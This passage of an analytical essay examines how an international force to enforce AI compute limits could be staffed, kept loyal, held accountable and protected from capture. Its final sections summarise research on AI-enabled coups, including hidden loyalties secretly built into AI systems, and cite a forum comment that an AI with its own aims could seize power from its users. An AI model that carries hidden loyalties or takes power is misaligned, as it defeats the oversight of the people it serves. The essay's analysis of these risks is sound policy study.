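Researchers could test some of these conditions on serving soldiers before any government creates a force. Each soldier would read about a raid on a hidden data centre, with five details chosen at random:

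- whether the Security Council, the AI council or only the soldier's own government had authorised the raid
- whether the evidence came from one country's spies or from independent inspectors
- whether the commander was a compatriot or a foreigner
- whether the countries that voted for the raid had sent soldiers of their own
- whether soldiers could raise objections privately

The soldiers would then answer four questions, one for each commitment. The last question should describe a specific act, such as handcuffing an unarmed technician, because people may interpret "use force" very differently.

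Using the formula given earlier, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions of one detail would take about 390 soldiers per version, or roughly 800 in total. The same 800 could test every detail that has two versions, since each soldier reads some version of all five details. The authority detail has three versions, so it would need about 1,200. Testing whether one detail changes the effect of another, such as whether independent evidence matters more under a foreign commander, would take about four times as many soldiers for an effect of the same size.

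Soldiers may hide their doubts in a survey if they think an officer will see their answers. Researchers can avoid this by giving half of them four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I would refuse to enter the building". Each soldier reports only how many statements he agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% would refuse, but no individual has admitted it. The method needs larger samples than a direct question does.

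Even soldiers who answer honestly can only predict what they would do, so the next step would be a pilot unit of 200 volunteers from several countries. It could test each commitment by observing how the volunteers behave. At the earlier figure of $90,000 per person, the unit would cost about $18 million a year.

| Commitment | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Enlist | Advertise the posts with honest details of pay, danger and length of service | Signed contracts and early resignations |
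| Deploy | Call the unit out several times without warning | Who boards the aircraft, and which governments object |
| Obey a dangerous order | Give teams difficult night entries with real but controlled risks | Refusals, and whether teams refuse together |
| Use force against people who have not attacked | Have actors play guards and technicians, and include innocent sites and unlawful orders | Refusals of lawful orders and obedience to unlawful ones |

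Researchers could present the full evidence to half of the unit's 20 ten-person teams before each exercise and give the rest only the order. With so few teams, they could detect only a large difference between the groups.

Even if none of the 200 refused a lawful order, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of people tested. Everyone in an exercise also knows that the guards are actors. The volunteers should therefore spend part of the year guarding monitored facilities whose owners have agreed to take them, where they would certainly experience boredom and might face real intruders.

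## When the target is a soldier's own country

A soldier's commitment is tested most when the force acts against her own country, its ally or the government that pays her. She has no conflict if the target is a company that her government wants stopped, because her country's law supports the force's action. The conflict arises when her government itself runs or shelters the prohibited project.

A force can then fail in four ways. A government may withdraw its contingent, individual soldiers may refuse to go, someone may leak the plan, or the force may split into national camps. Each needs its own safeguard, because a treaty clause that discourages governments from recalling their troops will not stop an officer from leaking the plan.

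The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem. States would act with their own forces, and Scher and colleagues ask other states only to stand aside, so no soldier would have to raid her own country. A shared force would not have this advantage.

### Governments that withdrew their troops

The UN sent troops to the Congo in July 1960, soon after the country became independent from Belgium. That September the Congolese president dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and the army then took power. Several governments that supported Lumumba blamed the UN for letting this happen. Omniatlas (1961), a history website, states that Yugoslavia, Ceylon, the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria), Indonesia, Morocco and Guinea withdrew their contingents in December. But Indonesian and Moroccan soldiers were still in the Congo in late February, so some of these governments only announced their decision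 to withdraw in December.

By that time the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, was asking 21 African governments for help. In the United Nations' *Master text of message to African States* (1961), he put the force at 17,500 and warned that it would shrink to 14,500 if Indonesia and Morocco left. His commanders wanted 23,000, because the Security Council had just authorised the use of force as a last resort to prevent civil war. Ethiopia, Sudan and Tunisia, which already had troops in the force, would not let their soldiers become parties to the conflict. Hammarskjöld suggested that UN soldiers could defend positions they held to prevent a civil war, but should not start an attack on an organised army. On those terms a contingent could guard a data centre but not take one from the host's army.

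Sudan also left, after its soldiers clashed with Congolese government troops in March 1961. But the force recovered. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had told parliament that a UN withdrawal would lead to "absolute chaos", according to The Press' *U.N. Force Reduced* (1960), and India sent a brigade in the spring. The force peaked at 19,828 in July, according to UN Peacekeeping. A five-month recovery is fast enough when the task is replacing guards, but much too slow when it is stopping a training run.

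The UN force in Sinai had separated Egypt and Israel for ten years, operating entirely from Egyptian-held territory because Israel refused to host it. On 18 May 1967 Egypt ended its consent, and UN Secretary-General U Thant agreed the same day to withdraw the force. Egyptian soldiers had already pushed UN sentries out of some of their posts, and the sentries had no mandate to resist.

U Thant defended himself in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967). He wrote that two governments had quickly told him they would take their contingents home, and that he expected others to follow if he refused Egypt's request. He wrote this in June, after war had broken out, but he had already given the same reason on 26 May in the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967). The troop numbers also support his account. India and Yugoslavia, which were friendly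 with Egypt and took its side, supplied 1,557 of the 3,378 troops, or 46%.

Canada supplied another 795, including the base units and the only air unit. Egypt regarded Canada as pro-Israeli and demanded that the Canadian troops leave first, and they had gone by 31 May. Nearly everyone else was still waiting for transport when war broke out on 5 June. Fifteen peacekeepers died, and the survivors ran short of water, food and medicine. The fighting caused most of these shortages, but losing the supply troops a week earlier probably made them worse.

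In January 1994, an informant warned Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN mission in Rwanda, that extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would leave. In April they murdered ten. Belgium took home its remaining troops, more than 400 of the best-equipped soldiers in the mission, and urged other governments to leave as well. The Security Council then voted to cut the mission from about 2,500 people to 270. Dallaire kept several hundred, many of them Ghanaian, who protected thousands of civilians. A government hiding a training run could likewise attack whichever contingent it thought would leave first.

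### Officers who refused and officers who leaked

In March 1914, when the government was preparing to deal with armed resistance in Ulster to Irish self-government, British officers refused in advance to act against people they sympathised with. The War Office had decided that officers whose homes were in Ulster could stay away from any operation there, but any others who refused would be dismissed. At the Curragh camp near Dublin, almost 60 cavalry officers, including their brigadier, Hubert Gough, chose dismissal. The government backed down and kept them. Excusing the Ulster officers was humane, but it forced every other officer to decide how he felt about the operation before anyone had ordered it.

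A leak can do more damage than a refusal, because the commander may not know about it. Alexander Watson's *Managing an 'Army of Peoples'* describes several from the Austro-Hungarian army in the First World War. In September 1917 Ljudevit Pivko, a decorated Slovene officer in temporary command of a battalion, opened his sector of the front at Carzano to the Italians. He and about 70 conspirators drugged the rest of the battalion, cut the telephone lines and posted guides. The Italian attack failed only because its commander did not trust them and advanced too slowly. A month later two Romanian officers betrayed the plan for the Caporetto offensive, but the offensive still succeeded and took 300,000 Italian prisoners.

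The Italians could not make good use of either warning. The operator of a data centre could use one more easily, because copying a model's weights takes less time than moving an army. Suppose that each person who knows the target has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If all 200 members of a response unit know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If only 20 planners know until the aircraft takes off, the chance of a leak before then is 18%.

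Hiding an operation from contributing governments is harder, because the command design described earlier gives them six hours to object. If the commander tells five governments and each has a 10% chance of warning the target, the chance of a leak is 41%. The host would receive official notice anyway when the unit began to move, so the commander should wait until then to tell contributors.

### How the Yugoslav People's Army broke up

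Yugoslavia deliberately mixed its conscripts and usually sent them to serve outside their home republics. It was less even-handed with officers, roughly 60% of whom were Serbs or Montenegrins, groups that made up less than 40% of the population. As the country fell apart in 1991, conscripts generally left the army first, then officers, and finally whole units.

| Period | Who left | What happened |
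|---|---|---|
| Early 1991 to July 1991 | Conscripts | Slovenia stopped sending recruits. During its ten-day war of independence, thousands of federal soldiers deserted or surrendered. |
| Summer and autumn 1991 | Officers | Many Slovenes and Croats joined the new national armies. Anton Tus, who had commanded the federal air force until that year, became Croatia's chief of staff in September. |
| From September 1991 | Garrisons and reservists | Croatian forces surrounded federal barracks, and several garrisons surrendered. In Serbia tens of thousands of men avoided mobilisation or deserted. |
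| May 1992 | Formations in Bosnia | Most of the soldiers and weapons there passed to a new Bosnian Serb army. |

These stages overlapped. Martin Špegelj, a retired federal general, became Croatia's defence minister in August 1990, well before most conscripts left. Some senior officers never left, such as the Slovene admiral Stane Brovet, who stayed on as deputy defence minister.

Conscripts had little to lose by leaving, and in July 1991 parents of soldiers serving in Slovenia burst into the Serbian parliament to demand their sons' return. Career officers depended on the federal army for their salary, pension and often their flat, so most waited until it was clear which state would employ them. An AI enforcement force could therefore expect its long-service staff to stay longer than soldiers on short tours. But it should not wait for whole units to defect before acting, because by then the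 national governments would control the weapons.

Serving away from home did not keep the conscripts loyal, and it made their families more anxious. The state also did not protect officers caught between the two sides. General Vladimir Trifunović surrendered the garrison at Varaždin in September 1991, which probably saved many of his conscripts' lives. A Croatian court convicted him of war crimes in his absence, and a Serbian court convicted him of treason.

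### Why the Habsburg army lasted

The army of Austria-Hungary called up its men in 1914 with posters in 15 languages, yet it held together for more than four years of war. The historian István Deák, in *Beyond Nationalism* (1990), gives much of the credit to professional officers, who swore their oath to the emperor personally and felt loyal to the ruling Habsburg dynasty rather than to any nation.

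Watson thinks this picture is too simple. Many officers had a national identity and were also loyal to the emperor. Stanisław Gayczak, a Polish reserve lieutenant with a German-speaking wife, saw no contradiction in playing the Austrian anthem and then a Polish national song. This is encouraging for an international force, since few recruits would give up their nationality for it.

Language rules also helped, because they let officers talk to their men about more than drill. Soldiers learned about 80 commands in German, and any language spoken by at least 20% of a regiment became one of its official languages. Career officers had three years to learn their regiment's languages. Those who failed could be denied promotion or even lose their posts.

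The war weakened this system. Professionals made up more than half of the officers in most infantry regiments in 1914, but only a quarter by 1916. The army commissioned 200,000 new officers, who usually spoke only German, or German and their own language. A reorganisation in spring 1917 then left many units with several minorities too small to reach the 20% threshold. Some platoon commanders could no longer speak to all their men. In September 1917 Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the army's former chief of staff, warned that soldiers from distrusted nationalities, isolated among people who spoke another language, would soon desert.

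Historians disagree about how much nationalism weakened the army. Manfred Rauchensteiner and Geoffrey Wawro think it seriously damaged performance, especially among Czechs, while John Schindler and Richard Lein see little connection between a soldier's nationality and how he fought. In one notorious case, a Czech regiment from Prague surrendered to the Russians in April 1915. Watson attributes the surrender mainly to the military situation, though he accepts that disloyal officers did serious harm later. He finds that passive officers were a more common problem than treacherous ones.

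Good leadership could improve how disaffected troops fought without changing what they believed. In 1918 the Polish officer Jan Romer took over a brigade that included many discontented Slovenes. He got them better food and rest areas and trained them with live ammunition. That June, the division his brigade belonged to won praise for capturing strong Italian positions. At the end of October, the Slovenes' regiment mutinied.

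By then new national governments were claiming the soldiers, and Hungary was calling its own troops home. The army lasted only a few days longer than the state. The Yugoslav army also broke up once its soldiers had another government to obey. An international force would be in that position from the start, because every soldier it borrowed would already have a government at home.

### Remedies and their costs

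The simplest remedy is to keep soldiers out of operations against their own state. In the five-country response unit described earlier, this removes a fifth of the soldiers. A spare platoon of 40 for each of the five response units would add 200 people, or $18 million a year at the earlier figure of $90,000 each. The rule should apply automatically, so that nobody has to choose in public as the officers at the Curragh did. But if the Finnish platoon stayed behind, Finland could infer that it was the target. The commander could hide this by leaving a randomly chosen platoon behind during frequent drills.

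Excluding allies as well would soon leave too few soldiers, and host countries might demand exclusions of their own. After the clashes of March 1961, a Congolese negotiator accepted UN troops at the port of Matadi but objected to the Sudanese. Hammarskjöld refused, writing in a United Nations message (1961) that the decision belonged to the UN alone.

Mixing nationalities within teams makes it harder for a group to leave with its weapons, but it does not prevent conspiracies. Pivko's plotters, for example, were mostly Czech officers and Bosnian Serb soldiers. Six months of language training for 1,000 response troops would cost about $45 million.

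Stationing soldiers abroad distances them from pressure at home, but the Yugoslav case suggests that this protects them little if their families stay behind. If half of the 1,000 response troops brought their families, housing and schools would cost $20 million a year, at $40,000 per household. The host country could also expel the troops, as Egypt did.

Governments have used families to control soldiers before. In August 1941 Stalin ordered the arrest of the families of officers who surrendered. An international body could protect a wife and children who live on its base, but not a soldier's parents or brothers at home. It should at least warn recruits of this risk before they sign.

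A soldier who disobeys her own government may need another country to live in, and asylum law does not reliably provide one. Andre Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic, deserted in Germany rather than return to Iraq and applied for asylum in 2008. Germany refused, and a Munich court upheld the decision in 2016. A limits agreement could require its parties to admit such soldiers and offer them citizenship. This would cost little money, but governments might stop lending troops if they saw it as an invitation to desert.

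Advance consent would give soldiers a legal answer to the charge that they are attacking their own country. But Burundi's refusal of African Union troops showed how easily a government can go back on its consent, and in Sinai the terms were also vague. Egypt had promised in 1956 to be guided "in good faith" by the UN resolution that created the force. In a 1957 memorandum, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957), Hammarskjöld considered whether Egypt's right to end its consent could be limited and concluded that Egypt would have to let the General Assembly consider a request for the force to leave. Ten years later U Thant called this a "purely private" understanding that bound neither Egypt nor himself, according to JTA's *U.N. Secretary General Takes Issue with Eban on Withdrawal of U.N.E.F*.

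A treaty should therefore state how long consent lasts after a government tries to end it, and who decides. Fewer governments would sign a treaty with such a clause. The clause would not stop an army that surrounded the guards, but it would make expelling them an obvious breach.

### Testing the force without its largest contributors

A designer can check how much a force depends on a few governments by working out what it would have left without the two largest suppliers of its soldiers, aircraft, intelligence, money and other needs. The force in Sinai would have failed this test because, without India and Canada, it would have kept 1,605 of its 3,378 troops but none of its base units or aircraft.

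Equal troop contributions do not solve the problem. Suppose ten countries, including the United States and China, each supply 100 of the 1,000 response troops. The United States supplies 12 of the force's 20 transport aircraft, China supplies four, and the other eight countries supply four between them. Each mission needs 200 soldiers and five aircraft, so the number of missions the force can run at once is the smaller of soldiers divided by 200 and aircraft divided by five, rounded down.

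Intelligence can be just as unequal. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has an 80% chance of finding a given hidden site, China 70% and all the others together 30%, each independently. As in the command design described earlier, the commander may act only if two sources agree.

| Who remains | Soldiers | Aircraft | Missions at once | Chance that two sources find the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
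| Everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 67% |
| All but the United States | 900 | 8 | 1 | 21% |
| All but China | 900 | 16 | 3 | 24% |
| All but both | 800 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

If both countries leave, the force loses a fifth of its soldiers and can no longer act. The remaining 800 soldiers would be enough for four missions if they had transport. A fifth aircraft from another country would restore one mission, so it would help more than hundreds of extra soldiers. A second independent source of intelligence would be harder to buy.

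### A force led by the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China is likely to be the only country to leave. If the United States broke the limits, China would have little reason to keep observing them, and some American allies might withdraw their troops, much as India and Yugoslavia sided with Egypt. The force could not coerce either nuclear power, so the test matters most when the violation is in another country that one of them protects.

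If a hidden data centre were found in a country that hosts American bases, the United States could let the council approve a raid and then say its aircraft were unavailable. China could offer its own aircraft, but the host would probably treat their arrival as a Chinese attack, and neutral contributors might leave the force rather than join the war that could follow. The table shows which tasks the force could still perform if both the United States and China stopped helping.

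| Task | Without the United States and China | What would make it more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Guard monitored facilities | Possible in other countries, but not inside the two if they expel the guards | Enough guards from other countries to run each gate |
| Escort inspectors | Possible, with a few hundred people on commercial flights | Flight permissions agreed in advance |
| Secure a site during an inspection | Possible if local police help | Technicians from several countries |
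| Seize smuggled chips | Much harder, because American companies hold many of the sales records | A full copy of the chip register in a neutral country |
| Disable a defended site | Impossible in the example above | At least five aircraft and two intelligence sources from other countries |

If a host country expels the guards, the expulsion itself warns the other parties. In Sinai, war began 18 days after Egypt withdrew its consent. In 18 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The other parties would therefore need to have agreed beforehand on what an expulsion triggers, such as an immediate halt to chip sales.

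The force would also lose funding if the United States and China left. Together they owe about half of the UN's peacekeeping budget. If they paid the same share of the $450 million a year estimated for guards and response troops at 200 sites, their departure would leave a gap of about $225 million a year. The parties could deposit that sum before the force began work, giving the remaining countries a year to find other funds or shrink the force to the tasks it could still perform.

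## Preventing abuse and takeover of the force

A force that could carry on without the United States and China would also be harder for them to stop if it went wrong. Individual soldiers could commit crimes, the council or a commander could use the force for purposes the treaty does not allow, or one state or faction could take it over. These dangers need different remedies, because a good court can punish a soldier for rape but can do little about a general who has already seized power.

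### Who can try an international soldier

| Person | Who can prosecute a crime committed abroad |
|---|---|
| Soldier in a UN contingent | Only the country that sent the soldier |
| UN staff member, police officer or military observer | The host country, but for official acts only if the secretary-general waives immunity |
| Soldier in the force that Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose | The UN, in areas it leases for the force |

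The last arrangement would not cover a soldier who shot a technician inside a data centre, because the UN would have exclusive jurisdiction only on its leased bases and raids take place outside them. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would also give the soldiers the privileges and immunities of UN personnel, which would probably block a trial in the host's courts. A limits agreement could close this gap by giving the soldier's own country the first chance to prosecute and letting a special court take over if that country did nothing.

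Victims also find it hard to sue the UN. A 1946 convention protects it from all lawsuits unless it waives its immunity. In return, the UN must offer some other way to settle private claims, but in practice it decides which claims qualify. In 2010 sewage from a base of Nepalese peacekeepers started a cholera epidemic in Haiti that killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. If a force enforcing AI limits had the same protection and wrecked a hospital's computers by mistake, the hospital might have nobody to sue. The parties to an AI agreement could set up an independent claims panel with its own funding before the force's first raid.

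### Sexual exploitation and Resolution 2272

Peacekeepers' record of sexual exploitation shows what can happen when only a soldier's home country can punish him. In 2017 the Associated Press counted almost 2,000 allegations against peacekeepers and other UN personnel over 12 years. At least 134 Sri Lankan soldiers exploited children in Haiti between 2004 and 2007. Sri Lanka brought 114 of them home, but none went to prison.

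In 2014 children in the Central African Republic told UN staff that French soldiers, who were not under UN command, had abused them. UN officials passed the reports from one office to another for months, and an independent panel later called this a gross institutional failure. In March 2016 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2272, which endorsed the secretary-general's decision to send home any unit when there was credible evidence that it had committed widespread or systematic abuse. The resolution also asked him to replace all of a country's units in a mission if that country failed to investigate allegations, punish offenders or report on its progress. Egypt abstained, arguing that this would punish whole contingents for the crimes of a few.

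The UN used this power in 2021, when it sent home Gabon's entire contingent of about 450 soldiers from the Central African Republic. But the resolution did not create a court, so governments still decide whether to prosecute. UN missions recorded roughly 70 allegations in 2015 and roughly 100 in 2024, when they had far fewer peacekeepers. Victims may have become more willing to report abuse, so the figures do not show that abuse increased.

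Guards at monitored facilities would live near the same towns for years and have similar opportunities for abuse. If sending a unit home left a gate unguarded, the commander would have a reason to ignore complaints against it. The force would therefore need spare guards to replace the unit, and investigators who do not report to the commander.

### The Dutch rulings on Srebrenica

Dutch courts have examined when a government is responsible for soldiers who wear UN insignia. After Srebrenica fell in July 1995, thousands of refugees sheltered in the Dutch battalion's compound at nearby Potočari. The Dutch soldiers then made them leave, and Bosnian Serb forces killed most of the men. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that decision a year later, so the victims' relatives sued the Netherlands instead of the UN.

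The first successful case concerned three men, an electrician who worked for the battalion and the father and brother of a UN interpreter. The government argued that only the UN could be responsible because the soldiers had been under UN command. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that responsibility depends on who had effective control of the particular act, and that a state and the UN can both be responsible. After the town fell, ministers and generals in The Hague had helped decide how the battalion and the refugees would leave.

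A larger case covered about 350 men whom the battalion sent out of the compound. In 2019 the Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10% of the relatives' losses, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of surviving if the battalion had let them stay. An appeal court had put the chance at 30%. The Netherlands was not liable for the battalion's earlier failure to defend the town, when the UN was in control.

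The European Court of Human Rights applied a different test in 2007, when it attributed the acts of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the UN because the Security Council kept ultimate authority over them. Under that test, a contributing government would rarely be liable.

Under the Dutch approach, a government takes on legal risk when it telephones its officer during a mission. It might take on some even if it does nothing, because in 2011 the appeal judges in the case of the three men also considered whether the state had the power to prevent what happened. A government that had six hours to object to a raid, as in the command design described earlier, would have that power. Contributors might therefore want the council to promise to cover any damages.

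These rulings required the state to pay damages. Dutch prosecutors decided not to charge the battalion's commander, Thom Karremans, or two other officers, and a court upheld that decision in 2015. The soldiers still lived with public blame for decades. In 2022 Mark Rutte, then prime minister, apologised to them because the government had sent them without adequate means to do the job. Anyone asked to join an enforcement force should know in advance who would pay damages, who could prosecute them and who would provide a lawyer.

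### Clark and Sohn's safeguards

Clark and Sohn planned a UN army for a world without national armies. No country could have fought this army if it had turned against them, so Clark and Sohn had to build the restraints into the force itself. Notes to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a critical article, describe several of their rules from 1960. Lopez-Claros and colleagues adapted the scheme in 2020. The last column applies the rules to the 1,000 response troops estimated earlier.

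| Safeguard | Rule | Effect on 1,000 troops |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality quota | At most 3% from one country (1960) or 5% (2020) | At most 30 or 50 per country, so at least 34 or 20 countries must take part |
| Mixed units | No unit of more than 100 from a single country (2020) | The quota is already stricter |
| Command | Nobody from the 12 most populous countries in the top command (1960) | Excludes Americans and Chinese |
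| Bases | None in those 12 countries (1960); 5–10% of the force in each of 11 to 20 regions (2020) | 50 to 100 soldiers in each region |
| Weapons | No weapons of mass destruction (2020) | No effect, since raids need none |
| Orders | No action without prior authorisation, except in self-defence (2020) | The commander cannot start a raid alone |
| Money | The General Assembly approves the budget (2020) | A wider body than the council could cut off funds |

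With a 5% quota, soldiers from at least 11 countries would have to conspire to form a majority. But the quota covers only people, and in the example used earlier, the United States supplied 12 of the force's 20 transport aircraft, so it could dominate operations with very few soldiers. If the 5% limit also applied to aircraft, each country could supply only one, and the force might struggle to find 20 countries with a suitable aircraft to spare.

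Dispersed bases have a similar drawback. A host government that seized one would capture at most 100 soldiers and a tenth of the weapons, but a mission of 200 would need troops from at least two regions, and assembling them would take hours the force may not have. A designer could accept fewer, larger bases for response troops and disperse the guards, who work at scattered sites anyway.

*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objects that barring the 12 most populous countries would make the strongest military powers insignificant by decree, and finds no evidence that this could work. It prefers the economist Thomas Schelling's suggestion to station the force inside the large industrial countries. Sohn had instead suggested islands such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon. An AI force would have little choice about where to station its guards, because most of the chips are in the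 United States and China.

The 1965 article is equally doubtful about Sohn's remedy for an over-ambitious general. Sohn wanted a committee of five or seven people, preferably from small countries, to command the force, so that the soldiers would not come to worship one leader. The article objects that he gave no evidence that a committee can command an army. A committee would certainly be a poor choice of commander when a training run may finish in 69 hours, but it could still appoint the commander, review his decisions and dismiss him. In the 2020 version, the terms of the military committee's first five members end one year apart, which makes it harder to replace them all at once.

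Baratta judges Clark and Sohn much more favourably, and considers their plan the clearest and most persuasive to come from the old movement for world federalism. Both judgements can be right, because a plan can have clear rules and still give powerful countries no reason to accept them.

Some people who wanted a strong UN did not want its weapons limited. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) examines a 1945 proposal by the American politician Harold Stassen for a UN air force with nuclear weapons. He hoped the force would control the bomb and stop it from spreading, but anyone who seized the force could have threatened any country in the world.

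A thousand lightly armed soldiers could not conquer much territory. The guards are a more serious risk because they would be stationed beside the most valuable computers in the world. Each facility would have about 20 guards, assuming four posts per site. If they joined a faction that also had skilled engineers, they could lock out the inspectors and start a training run. The force can make this harder by keeping guards out of the computer halls, keeping weapons away from technicians, and having a different organisation control the power supply from outside the gate.

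### Money, expiry dates and outside courts

Legislatures have long used money and time limits to control armies. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted to maintain an army had to keep calling Parliament. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at once. Under a limits agreement, the council could command the force while a conference of all parties approved its funding.

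This conflicts with the reserve fund proposed earlier, which would keep the force running for a year if the United States and China left. A rebellious commander could use the same money to keep the force running under his or her own control. An independent bank could hold the fund and release it monthly unless the conference voted to stop payment.

Expiry dates can also end a force while it is still needed. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN force in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. China said the country was stable and no longer needed the force, but the next month NATO began bombing neighbouring Yugoslavia, and refugees from Kosovo poured into Macedonia. If renewal requires consensus, any council member can end the force by withholding its agreement. For the guards, renewal every two or three years by a two-thirds majority without a veto would be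 safer, but permission for a raid should lapse within days.

Outside courts work more slowly but can force changes. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of financing terrorism, and governments froze his assets. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights because he had no proper chance to answer the evidence. The following year, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would go further by requiring all states to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. They also suggest an oversight body to monitor the force. A court could not stop a raid that lasts an hour, but commanders have a reason to keep honest records if they expect judges to read them.

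### Whether AI limits invite authoritarian rule

Even a force that obeys its mandate could serve an oppressive system. Enforcing AI limits requires governments to gather chips into known buildings, watch what people compute and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers. The mandate would also tend to grow. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. The draft restricts research partly to avoid this, but this puts more scientists under surveillance.

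Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because someone who built and controlled a superintelligence might gain military and economic power that nobody could challenge. They expect a private company to build it with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control. A halt would give the world time to create institutions first. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that multilateral controls, narrow powers and openness would limit abuse.

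The reply persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. It also compares a world with limits to one in which the race succeeds, although limits could fail and leave the surveillance in place. Suppose an unchecked race has a 10% chance of ending in permanent rule by a small group, and an agreement halves that chance. The agreement would then reduce the overall danger only if its enforcement system had less than about a 5% chance of producing a tyranny. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

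Scher and colleagues also don't explain who would restrain the two governments that run the system. Narrow powers and openness depend on courts, journalists and opposition parties, which are weak in China and could weaken in the United States. Ending the halt is also a problem, because the leaders who decided whether the conditions for lifting the limits had been met would benefit from keeping control. The suggested conditions include years of success in making AI safe, broad agreement among experts and an internationally monitored development project. World leaders might also require progress against the concentration of power. An expiry date would force leaders to defend the system regularly, though it could also end the limits before AI was safe.

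### Machines in place of soldiers

Human soldiers are a safeguard against takeover. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers with the help of a parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion, hoping to stop Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle ordered the army not to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on their transistor radios and refused to cooperate with the coup, which collapsed within five days.

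People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the state, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a few leaders would not need anyone's consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them, someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself. The paper recommends that developers and governments make AI refuse to help with coups, inspect it for hidden loyalties and share access to powerful systems more widely.

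Suppose a takeover needs 200 human soldiers, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting the plot. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If 200 machines run the same software, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance that any of them refuses stays near 2%. Human soldiers are also likely to leak a secret raid for the same reason, as in the earlier example, so a force that relies on them to prevent coups has to accept some leaks.

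But soldiers are an unreliable restraint. They often follow their friends rather than decide independently, and one refusal rarely stops a plot. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. Machines would also solve many of the problems that borrowed soldiers create. They have no home country, no family for a government to threaten and nobody to mourn them, so governments would have less reason to withdraw them. They also would not sexually exploit the people living near a base.

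Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI weapons can fail suddenly in unfamiliar surroundings. A system tested only in temperate parts of Europe might perform badly in the tropics, and one patrolling a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. Operators may trust a system too much to notice its mistakes, and may not be able to find out afterwards why it fired. The paper also points out that no binding standards govern how states design, test or deploy such weapons. An enforcement force would face unfamiliar surroundings on almost every mission, because each hidden data centre would be in a different place.

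### AI agents that follow treaties

Machines could in principle also be built to refuse some orders. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to obey their government except when an order would break a chosen treaty. The treaty could forbid agents from supporting a coup or attacking another country's critical infrastructure. States would then need less trust in one another's promises, because their agents would comply with the treaty automatically.

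An agent like this in an enforcement force could check whether the council had authorised a raid and whether the host had refused inspectors, and stay on the ground unless both were true. It would not give in to pressure from its comrades, as a frightened recruit might. *Treaty-Following AI* also proposes making the state that deploys an agent legally responsible for what it does. This would avoid some of the argument over control that took Dutch courts years to settle, although a force belonging to several states would need its own rule.

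The proposal still depends on whoever controls the software. A government could remove the restriction before a coup, or show the agent a forged authorisation. Other states would want to inspect the software to prevent this, but governments are especially reluctant to reveal military software. Treaties also contain vague phrases. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows force on "credible evidence", which American and Chinese agents might interpret differently. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests using the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties or setting up a special tribunal, but a tribunal could not rule during a raid. The paper also acknowledges that the technical problems remain unsolved.

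Those problems are especially awkward for a force that exists to limit AI. Scher and colleagues want a halt because nobody can be sure how an advanced AI will act in situations that differ from its training, and because users can still trick current models into breaking their rules. If they are right, arming such a system would be reckless. According to a comment on a forum post about the paper *AI-enabled coups*, people who seize power with AI have to trust it and cannot easily use other humans to keep it under control, so a system with aims of its own could take power from them.

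The force could use only models that already exist, but a violator might build a better one. If the council exempted the force so that it could train stronger models, this would create the exclusive access to powerful AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Other countries would also reasonably ask why the limits did not apply to the enforcers.

Simpler machines avoid much of this difficulty. The MIRI draft deliberately allows narrow AI such as self-driving cars, and a robot needs nothing more advanced to carry cameras into a building or disconnect a power cable. Such a robot could spare soldiers the most dangerous part of a raid. People from several countries would still decide whether to enter and whether to fire, and any of them could refuse.
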